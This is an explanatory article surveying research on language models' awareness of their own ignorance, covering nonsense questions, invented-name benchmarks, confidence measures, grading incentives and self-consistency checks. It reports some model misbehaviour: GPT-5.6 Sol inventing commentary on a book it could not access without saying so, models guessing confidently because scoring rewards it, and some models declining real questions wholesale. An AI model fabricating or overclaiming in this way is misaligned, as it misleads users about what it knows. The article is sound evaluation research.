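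*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a fuller test of this prompt, with 13 examples, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 new nonsense questions. The one it missed was about the volume of a square, which people get wrong too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it rejected were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

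Other mistakes suggest that GPT-3 was partly reacting to surface features. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. The tester noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, and adding two sensible ones fixed the problem. The prompt also contained a nonsense question about where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 rejected a question about where people learn to play it.

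The prompt also makes nonsense much easier to detect. Suppose one question in 1,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that is about 4,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If five questions in 13 are nonsense, as in the prompt's examples, evidence about six times as likely is enough, and an odd combination of words could easily provide that.

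Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones and would reject meaningful questions if they were strange enough. The "yo be real" prompt couldn't test this well because it offered only two choices, and people may also say "be real" to a sensible question that nobody would expect them to answer. Davis therefore allowed three kinds of reply: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense.

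Davis asked 25 questions and reported all of them. GPT-3 answered seven, five of them correctly. It responded "yo be real" to four, including a sensible one about whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It responded "I don't know" to the other 14, several of which were easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

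Davis concluded that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and warned that the sample was very small. Most of the questions were meaningful, so the trial is better evidence about false rejections than about how well GPT-3 caught nonsense. The results support Davis's suspicion but don't prove it. Davis also tried some of the questions with the two-choice prompt, and GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had earlier said "I don't know", so whether it seemed to recognise its ignorance depended on whether the prompt offered a way to express it.

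### Nonsense questions in 2026

Current models no longer need a special prompt to reject nonsense, but they differ widely in how often they do. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 contains 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics and look legitimate but make no sense. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, reported that the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings.

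| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Letting a model reason for longer often didn't help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

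Ashita Orbis argues in a critique of *BullshitBench v2* that its ranking mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage. The results for GPT-5.5 chat, added to the benchmark's repository in May 2026, show how much this can matter. The judges graded 34 of its replies as clear pushback, 39 as partial and 27 as acceptance. Its detection rate is 34% if only clear pushback counts, but it noticed at least some problem in 73 of the 100 questions. The benchmark also contains no sensible questions, so a model that challenged everything would get a perfect score.

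### Invented names

Nonsense questions test whether a model notices that a question is incoherent. Questions about invented names imitate a gap in knowledge more closely, because "tell me about this plant" is a coherent request even when the plant doesn't exist. *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Temizel, 2024) is an early set of such questions, built from made-up terms, on which leading models scored only 3–11%.

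Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, invented names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names and checked the results against databases of real ones. This produced 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For businesses, events and products, they had two language models propose names and a third combine them, because models often recognise names they generated themselves. They kept only the 1,950 names that a web search didn't find.

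They then asked about each name using one of ten wordings, such as "Can you describe…?" or "I'm curious about…". Another model classified each reply by whether it treated the named thing as real, and its labels matched those of human judges about 95% of the time. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treated the thing as real.

| Model | Mixed species and medicine names | Invented businesses, events and products |
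|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the invented businesses, events and products. One likely reason is that a Latin name includes the genus, and a model that has learned about the genus can say plausible things about any species in it, real or invented. A low acceptance rate doesn't always mean that the model recognised the names as fake. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss the invented medicines, but they also decline to discuss real ones.

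Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, applied the idea to bacteria. They wanted to use language models to fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits, and needed a way to screen out invented answers. They made 200 fictional names, 50 of each of four kinds:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field";
- invented Latin, such as "Solispira lumina";
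- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum";
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Temporibacter coli".

The model had to rate its knowledge of an invented species as limited, moderate or extensive, and any of these ratings counted as a hallucination. The question came in three forms. The first had no "NA" (not available) option, which forces the model to claim some knowledge, according to the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*. The second told the model to reply "NA" if it had no information or the species wasn't real. The third did the same and defined each level in detail, for instance by the number of scientific articles about the species.

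Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed some knowledge of 1.5% of the fictional species under the first form, 0.5% under the second and none under the third. The smaller Llama 3 8B claimed some knowledge of 98%, 97.5% and 74%. Allowing it to answer "NA" made almost no difference, and adding detailed definitions helped somewhat.

Münch and colleagues then gave the third form to 57 models. About a third of all replies claimed knowledge. The error rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%. But when the researchers asked about real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" about twice as often as other models.

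*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) has the largest set, with 62,411 names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "Delta Air train crash". It includes only names that never appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This is a good but imperfect test of nonexistence, since a later web search on part of the set flagged 4.6% of the names as existing. Removing them didn't change the findings.

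Jung and Gonen asked some questions that left open whether the thing existed ("Does the term actually exist?") and others that assumed it did ("What does it mean?"). On average, the six small open models that they tested on the whole set went along with the fake 16% of the time when the question was about its existence and 33% of the time when it was about its meaning. The difference was larger for some newer models. On a sample of invented technical terms, these were the results for three Gemini models:

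| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

The newer models did no better than the older one on these terms. A model that defines a fake term would often have rejected it if asked directly, so accepting a fake doesn't prove that the model couldn't have spotted it. This resembles a recall failure, where whether the model gives the right answer depends on how the tester asks.

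Larger models didn't always accept fewer invented terms. When asked what the terms meant, Llama 3.3 70B treated 51% as real, compared with 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found false information about related things in 11. For example, a Mistral 7B response expressed doubt that the Delta Air train crash was well known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

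### A book the model cannot read

Another test from 2026 uses a real book, Derek Winterbottom's *Doctor Fry*, a 1977 biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School. The printer made only 2,000 copies. The tester found one in a second-hand bookshop but could find no digital version. Models answered questions about Fry's life well because scattered facts about him are online, so the tester asked about the text instead. One question was what the model made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities in the chapter on his time at Durham.

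OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the web and found that Fry had played in the Durham School team in 1869 and 1870. It then called Winterbottom's account "slightly generous" and attributed the supposed exaggeration to the author's admiration for Fry. According to the tester, who had read the book, these comments had nothing to do with what Winterbottom wrote. The tester repeated the question at several reasoning settings, and the model never disclosed that it had no access to the book. When the tester also asked it to be humble and avoid unsubstantiated claims, it disclosed this only at the lowest setting. At the other settings, it mostly kept its conclusions but called them "cautious" or "tentative".

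This test has an advantage over invented names because the book, the author and the headmaster are all real, so nothing in the question looks fake. The model lacks only the passage. The test also shows that a search tool can make a guess more convincing by surrounding it with true facts. But the result comes from one question about one book, put to one model at different settings. The test works only if the book is really unavailable to the model, which is harder to establish than that a made-up name doesn't exist, and each new test requires somebody to find and read another obscure book. The result also can't show whether the model failed to detect that it lacked the text or had learned in training not to mention it.

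### Mixing real items with fakes

A weakness of several of these tests is that they reward a model for saying no. Psychologists have the same problem with people who claim to know more than they do. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues described the over-claiming technique, in which people rate their familiarity with a list of names and terms. Most of the items are real, but the researchers invented some as foils. The foils help distinguish people who are well informed from those who just claim to know everything.

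Giving a published questionnaire of this kind to a language model isn't very informative. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT made no mistakes the first two times it took an over-claiming questionnaire, after which the study dropped the measure. The invented items may have been too easy to spot, or GPT's training text may have included the questionnaire. Newly invented items avoid the second problem.

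Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such lists, separates two things that affect the results. It assumes that each item produces some degree of familiarity, and that a person or model claims to know every item above a cutoff. Familiarity follows one bell curve for foils and another, further to the right, for real items. The distance between the two curves is the sensitivity, *d*′. The cutoff, *c*, measures willingness to claim: it is negative for a model that claims freely and positive for a cautious one. Let *R* be the share of real items claimed and *F* the share of foils claimed. Then

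*d*′ = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*R*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. Take two imaginary models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real items claimed | 80% | 60% |
| Foils claimed | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 |
| Cutoff, *c* | −0.16 | 0.51 |

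The two models separate real items from foils about equally well, and Model 1 claims three times as many foils mainly because it is more willing to claim items in general. If Model 1 raised its cutoff until it claimed only 10% of the foils, it would still claim about 53% of the real items, not far below Model 2's 60%. Their sensitivities correspond to AUROCs of 0.83 for Model 1 and 0.86 for Model 2. A test with 100 real items and 100 foils would clearly show the difference in cutoff, but a gap in sensitivity this small could easily be chance, and establishing it would take more than 1,000 of each.

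In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues also asked short factual questions based on Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B attempted only 43% of these and accepted 7% of the fakes, averaged over the two kinds. GPT-4o attempted 96% and accepted 42%. If an attempt counts as a claim, the same calculation gives a *d*′ of about 1.3 for Llama and 1.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore separated real questions from fake ones better, and Llama's low acceptance of fakes owes a lot to a general reluctance to answer. The comparison is rough because the real questions asked for one precise fact while the fake ones asked for a description, so the models could also have been responding to the format.

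Jung and Gonen similarly found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B rejected the most fakes but also tended to decline more questions about common, real things.

### Spotting a fake and noticing ignorance

One objection to all these tests is that recognising a fake may be a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a real fact. For example, "Amber Field" doesn't look like the name of a bacterium, so a model can reject it without assessing its own knowledge.

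The *HalluLens* figures give some support to this objection. GPT-4o separated real questions from fakes better than Llama 3.1 405B, but it still guessed about real things, answering 43% of all real questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Llama.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested the objection more directly. They asked models the same kinds of question about made-up artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each group had 50 questions. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up item has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure one has just enough to prompt a guess.

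Jung and Gonen found contrary evidence when they compared how often eight models abstained on invented names and on rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the two abstention rates had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between the rates for invented and common names was only 0.31. Two human raters found the invented names about as plausible as the rare real ones.

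The two results are compatible. A high correlation means that models which decline more fakes also decline more rare items, but the two rates can still be very different. A model could reject 90% of fakes and only half of the rare names it knows nothing about. Some of the correlation may also reflect a general willingness to decline. The weaker correlation with common names suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, although many models rarely decline questions about common things, which leaves less variation to correlate. The evidence supports using fakes to predict which models will be more cautious about obscure names, but not to estimate how often a model will admit ignorance of real ones.

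Foils can also test real facts if the invented part is the answer instead of the subject. In an experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged four answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions: its own and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o. One wrong answer was plausible and of the right type, one was clearly wrong but on the right topic, and one came from an unrelated field. The prompt called all four the candidate's answer, so no label identified the model's own. The study measured sensitivity and cutoff for each kind. This test is closer to the skill in dispute because every question is about something real and the model can't succeed by spotting a strange name.

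Most invented-name tests check only whether a model recognises a name. DeepSeek-V3 could reject every fictional computer scientist on a list and still make up Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai is a real person whose papers it may well have encountered in training, so recognising his name would give it no reason to abstain.

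## What a model says about its own confidence, and when it declines to answer

A tester who wants to know whether DeepSeek-V3 has learned Kalai's birthday can also ask the model how sure it is. There are three ways to ask, and they measure different things.

| Reading | What the model receives | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A request for a percentage | The number that the model writes |
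| P(True) | The question with a proposed answer, such as 3 July, and the options "true" and "false" | The probability of "true" |
| P(IK), short for "I know" | The question alone, before any answer | A predicted chance that the model will answer correctly |

A written percentage is ordinary output, so training that changes how a model talks about confidence also changes the number. P(True) uses the model's token probabilities instead of its wording, but it judges only one proposed answer. P(IK) estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. A model could rightly give 3 July a low P(True) and still have a high P(IK) if 3 July was wrong but most of its other sampled answers would be correct.

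### Self-assessment in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK). Its experiments mainly used four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, that had only been pretrained.

In the P(True) tests, each model judged answers it had sampled itself. Without worked examples, the probabilities were mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. This difference grew with model size.

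Models of every size found it harder to sort right from wrong among their own answers than among answers written by smaller models. A model's wrong answers are usually ones to which it gives a fair amount of probability, so they tend to look plausible when it judges them too. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped on short factual questions, but less on long answers such as computer code.

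For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the share that were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. The table gives the largest model's AUROC, first after training on trivia only, then after training on the first four tasks.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
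|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictor worked well on new trivia questions but less consistently on other tasks. On LAMBADA, the version trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly every passage, including those the model completed correctly.

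P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the predictor only on questions without added text.

An AUROC of 0.86 doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a predictor could reach it by learning which questions are hard for any model. Such difficulty is question-side information, meaning that it can be predicted from the question without looking at the model that answers. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but different training text. They selected 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right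 and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model was therefore slightly more confident on the questions it got right, by an average of about six percentage points.

They also trained each model to predict the other's results. For A's results, a predictor built from B did as well as one built from A, with an AUROC of 0.86 for both. For B's results, the predictor built from B did slightly better, with 0.87 against 0.85. So most of a predictor's success doesn't depend on being built from the model whose answers it predicts.

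Kadavath and colleagues only briefly tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten points, and didn't pursue it after early experiments showed no major gains. They also looked briefly at a model further trained on human preferences. Its multiple-choice probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem.

### Self-assessment in newer models

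The confidence percentages that models state have been unreliable on hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam asks models 2,500 expert-level questions and also asks for their confidence. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in mid-2025 every reported score was below 30% and most models had a calibration error above 70%, because they were usually confident even though they were usually wrong. These figures predate the current generation of models, and the exam's difficulty makes overconfidence especially visible.

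Without special training, models have also proved unreliable at predicting, before they answer, whether they can solve a problem. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families. Before attempting a maths or science problem, a model had to choose between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. The model then attempted the problem five times. It counted as able to solve an open maths problem if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

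The choices were scored by macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the problems a model can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1. With instructions alone, the four Qwen3 models scored 0.49–0.53 on maths and 0.42–0.46 on science. The OLMo2 models did better, especially on maths. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, the six models scored 0.75–0.89 on maths and 0.57–0.69 on science, and they solved problems about as well as before.

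Training the models to reproduce the right choice directly was simpler, but it often greatly reduced their ability to solve the problems. On average, they kept about a third of their original performance on maths and a fifth on science. The choices they had learned were based on abilities they no longer had.

A model can attempt about as many problems as it can solve and still misjudge which ones it can solve. In one of the other methods, Qwen3-4B was trained on explanations written by a stronger model. It then chose to attempt 82.4% of the maths problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were correct. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of those choices would have been correct. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were correct.

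Yang and colleagues tested problem-solving, so their results may not carry over to recalling facts such as a birthday. The results do show that retraining can improve a small model's poor self-assessment, and that self-assessment can take little computation. The retrained Qwen3-4B used about 151 tokens to make each choice and scored 0.80 on maths, while two methods that compared five full answers scored 0.78 and 0.75.

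### Why grading rewards a guess

Even if training can improve self-assessment, finished models still guess often. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how the field grades them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

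In one review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than it gives an answer rated fair that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that gets a model to admit more often that it doesn't know can appear to make the model worse.

Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

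| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an instruction making clear that guessing carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini then declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the ordinary test because it declined questions, not because it knew less.

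### The penalty that makes honesty pay

School exams have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in the question. The tester picks a confidence target *t*, such as 75%, and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*).

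Suppose the model's chance of being right is *p*. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The right-hand side is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when *p* is smaller. Since declining scores 0, answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists it as 2, which would set the target at two thirds.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. With a 90% chance, answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. A target of 0 removes the penalty, leaving ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

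A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for declining and zero for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this version, rescaled to match the penalties, to test four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA. The next table shows the average score per question with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
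| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt included the rule, and they declined more often as the stated target rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, it reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty.

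This is good evidence that accuracy scores can count against a safer method. It is weaker evidence that grading is the main reason finished models hallucinate, because the experiment didn't involve training models under different grading rules. The negative scores also suggest that, even with a clear reason to decline, the models either misjudged their chances of being right or failed to act on them. Training with penalties might fix this, as reinforcement learning did for the small models on maths, but stating the penalty in the prompt did not.

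Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot something. A model that declines at the right times under stated rules may therefore still misjudge when to answer in ordinary use, where it has to decide for itself how serious a mistake would be.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Some benchmarks already penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declined questions count as zero. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

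When the benchmark came out in November 2025, leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, so they scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). An updated version followed in October 2026, with 3,000 questions that models answer without tools. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and gets 79% of the questions right. Since the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the remaining 9% or so. When it commits to an answer, it is right about 87% of the time, well above the 50% target. The same answers would score about 43 if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3, and about −29 if it were 9.

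The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 didn't get 21% of the questions right, including 12% that it answered wrong, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. This rate can rise as a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to all the questions it now declines and still got the same 12% wrong, its hallucination rate would be 100%.

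A low hallucination rate can be misleading in the opposite direction. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. This means LFM3-1.7B declines or only partly answers 92% of the questions it doesn't get right. As with invented names, a low rate may only reflect a general reluctance to answer, so it should be read alongside accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues argued that special hallucination tests would change little as long as the main rankings left them out. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this concern in its overall ranking, which gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on these questions and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

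### Confidence shown by choices

A model's statements about its confidence may copy the way people write about theirs. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by inferring confidence from the model's decisions. In its Delegate Game, a model answers each of a series of hard questions or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability. The researchers have already tested the model alone on every question, so they know which ones it gets right. If the model can tell which questions it will miss, it should pass those on, and its accuracy on the rest should rise.

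On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, eight of 11 models improved by more than chance. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, only two did. The researchers then added answer choices to the factual questions and removed them from the science questions. Several models that had failed on the factual questions now succeeded, and most did worse on the science questions.

Some models passed on too many questions, and some changed a right answer to a wrong one between the two rounds. Both lower the score, so this result alone doesn't show that the models can judge their knowledge only when the right answer is in front of them. The study therefore also computed the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right the first time. By this measure, most models did better than chance in all four combinations of subject and format.

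The highest correlation was 0.32, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. If a model knew half the answers and passed on half the questions, a correlation of 0.32 would mean it chose correctly whether to answer or pass 66 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even this may overstate the models' ability, because they can use clues such as the length of the question. After the researchers adjusted for some of these clues, five models still showed a significant effect in every combination: Grok-3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two versions of Claude Sonnet.

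Models' willingness to answer varied separately from their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, much as the cutoff and sensitivity do in tests with foils. Grok-3 was among the better models at telling them apart but passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 passed on too few. The pattern was similar when the models had no teammate and could skip a question instead. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

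Another experiment in the same study, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question it has already answered, tell it that its answer was wrong, and instruct it to choose another. They don't show it the earlier answer, so to follow the instruction reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. For comparison, on other runs they tell it that its answer was lost and that it should choose again.

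Several of the newer models changed their answers more often after the first message than after the second, as they should if they can predict their own answers. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 also spread their probabilities more widely across the options in the game, which would produce more changes without any self-prediction. The researchers call the success limited and suspect that all but one of the models used a workaround of this kind.

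### Whether a self-report reads an inner state

Correlations like these can't show where a model's confidence comes from. It may come from an internal signal of the model's own uncertainty, or from cues an outsider could also use, such as the fact that birthdays of little-known people are hard to find. These two sources are hard to tell apart because nobody knows beforehand how a model's hidden states represent its uncertainty about a particular fact.

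Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called concept injection, in which the experimenter creates an internal state and then checks whether the model reports it. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before the concept had influenced its text, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

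Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never reported an injection when there was none, so a bias toward saying yes doesn't explain the successes. Weak injections went undetected, and strong ones made the output incoherent.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to P(True). Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from words someone else inserted. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's internal activity before that word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier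 internal activity, not only on whether the word fitted the text.

These results show that a model's reports about itself can sometimes depend on its hidden states, but not that a stated confidence of 95% does. An injected concept is an artificial and fairly strong disturbance, and Claude still missed most of the injections. Doubt about a birthday may affect the hidden states much less. A closer test would change how certain a model is about one fact, keep the question the same, and check whether the stated percentage changed accordingly.

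## Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, without relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. A model should repeat the same date for a birthday it has learned and give different dates when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's birthday. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. Across repeated samples, a model should nearly always complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but it will name various professions after "John Smith is a".

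This kind of test doesn't require reference answers, but it must include a way to decide whether two answers agree, which is harder when the answers are sentences than when they are dates.

### Comparing a text with other versions of it

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style articles on 238 subjects, mostly people. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, then checks each article sentence by sentence:

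1. Generate the article at a temperature of 0.
2. Generate 20 more articles from the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
3. For each sentence of the first article, ask a language model whether each of the other 20 supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. Average the 20 numbers. If 18 articles fail to support a sentence and two support it, its score is 0.9.

Annotators had checked all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them. The study's main measure summarises the share of flagged sentences that are false as the detector flags more of them. Random flagging scores 73 out of 100, the same as the share of false sentences overall. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. A version that needs much less computation, which looks for the word in each sentence that appears least often across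 the samples, scored 85.6. It was harder to find wholly invented sentences in articles that were not entirely invented. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on that task, and random flagging scored 29.7.

The full check took 38,160 yes/no questions, which cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices. Using four samples instead of 20 would have avoided most of that expense, and it lowered the correlation between the method's scores for whole articles and the annotators' scores only from 0.78 to 0.76. Checking against an outside source, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, still worked better than checking against samples, with a correlation of 0.86.

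### Grouping answers by meaning

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A measure that counts them as disagreement will make a model look unsure when only its wording varies. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to avoid this. It has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in their main tests, judges whether one answer implies the other in the context of the question. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
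3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ *p*꜀ ln *p*꜀, where *p*꜀ is the share of the probability in group *c*.

If the tester can see token probabilities, they calculate *p*꜀ by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise, *p*꜀ is the group's share of the ten answers, and this simpler version performed about as well.

Suppose a model gives 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. Then

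SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. Other sets of ten dates give these values:

| Ten sampled dates | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same, and right | 0 |
| All the same, and wrong | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Groups of five, three and two | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

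The formula doesn't use the correct date, so ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. The groups of five, three and two likewise score 1.03 whether or not 3 July is correct. The last row shows the highest score possible with ten samples, 2.30, even though a model that guessed evenly among 365 dates would have a true entropy of 5.90.

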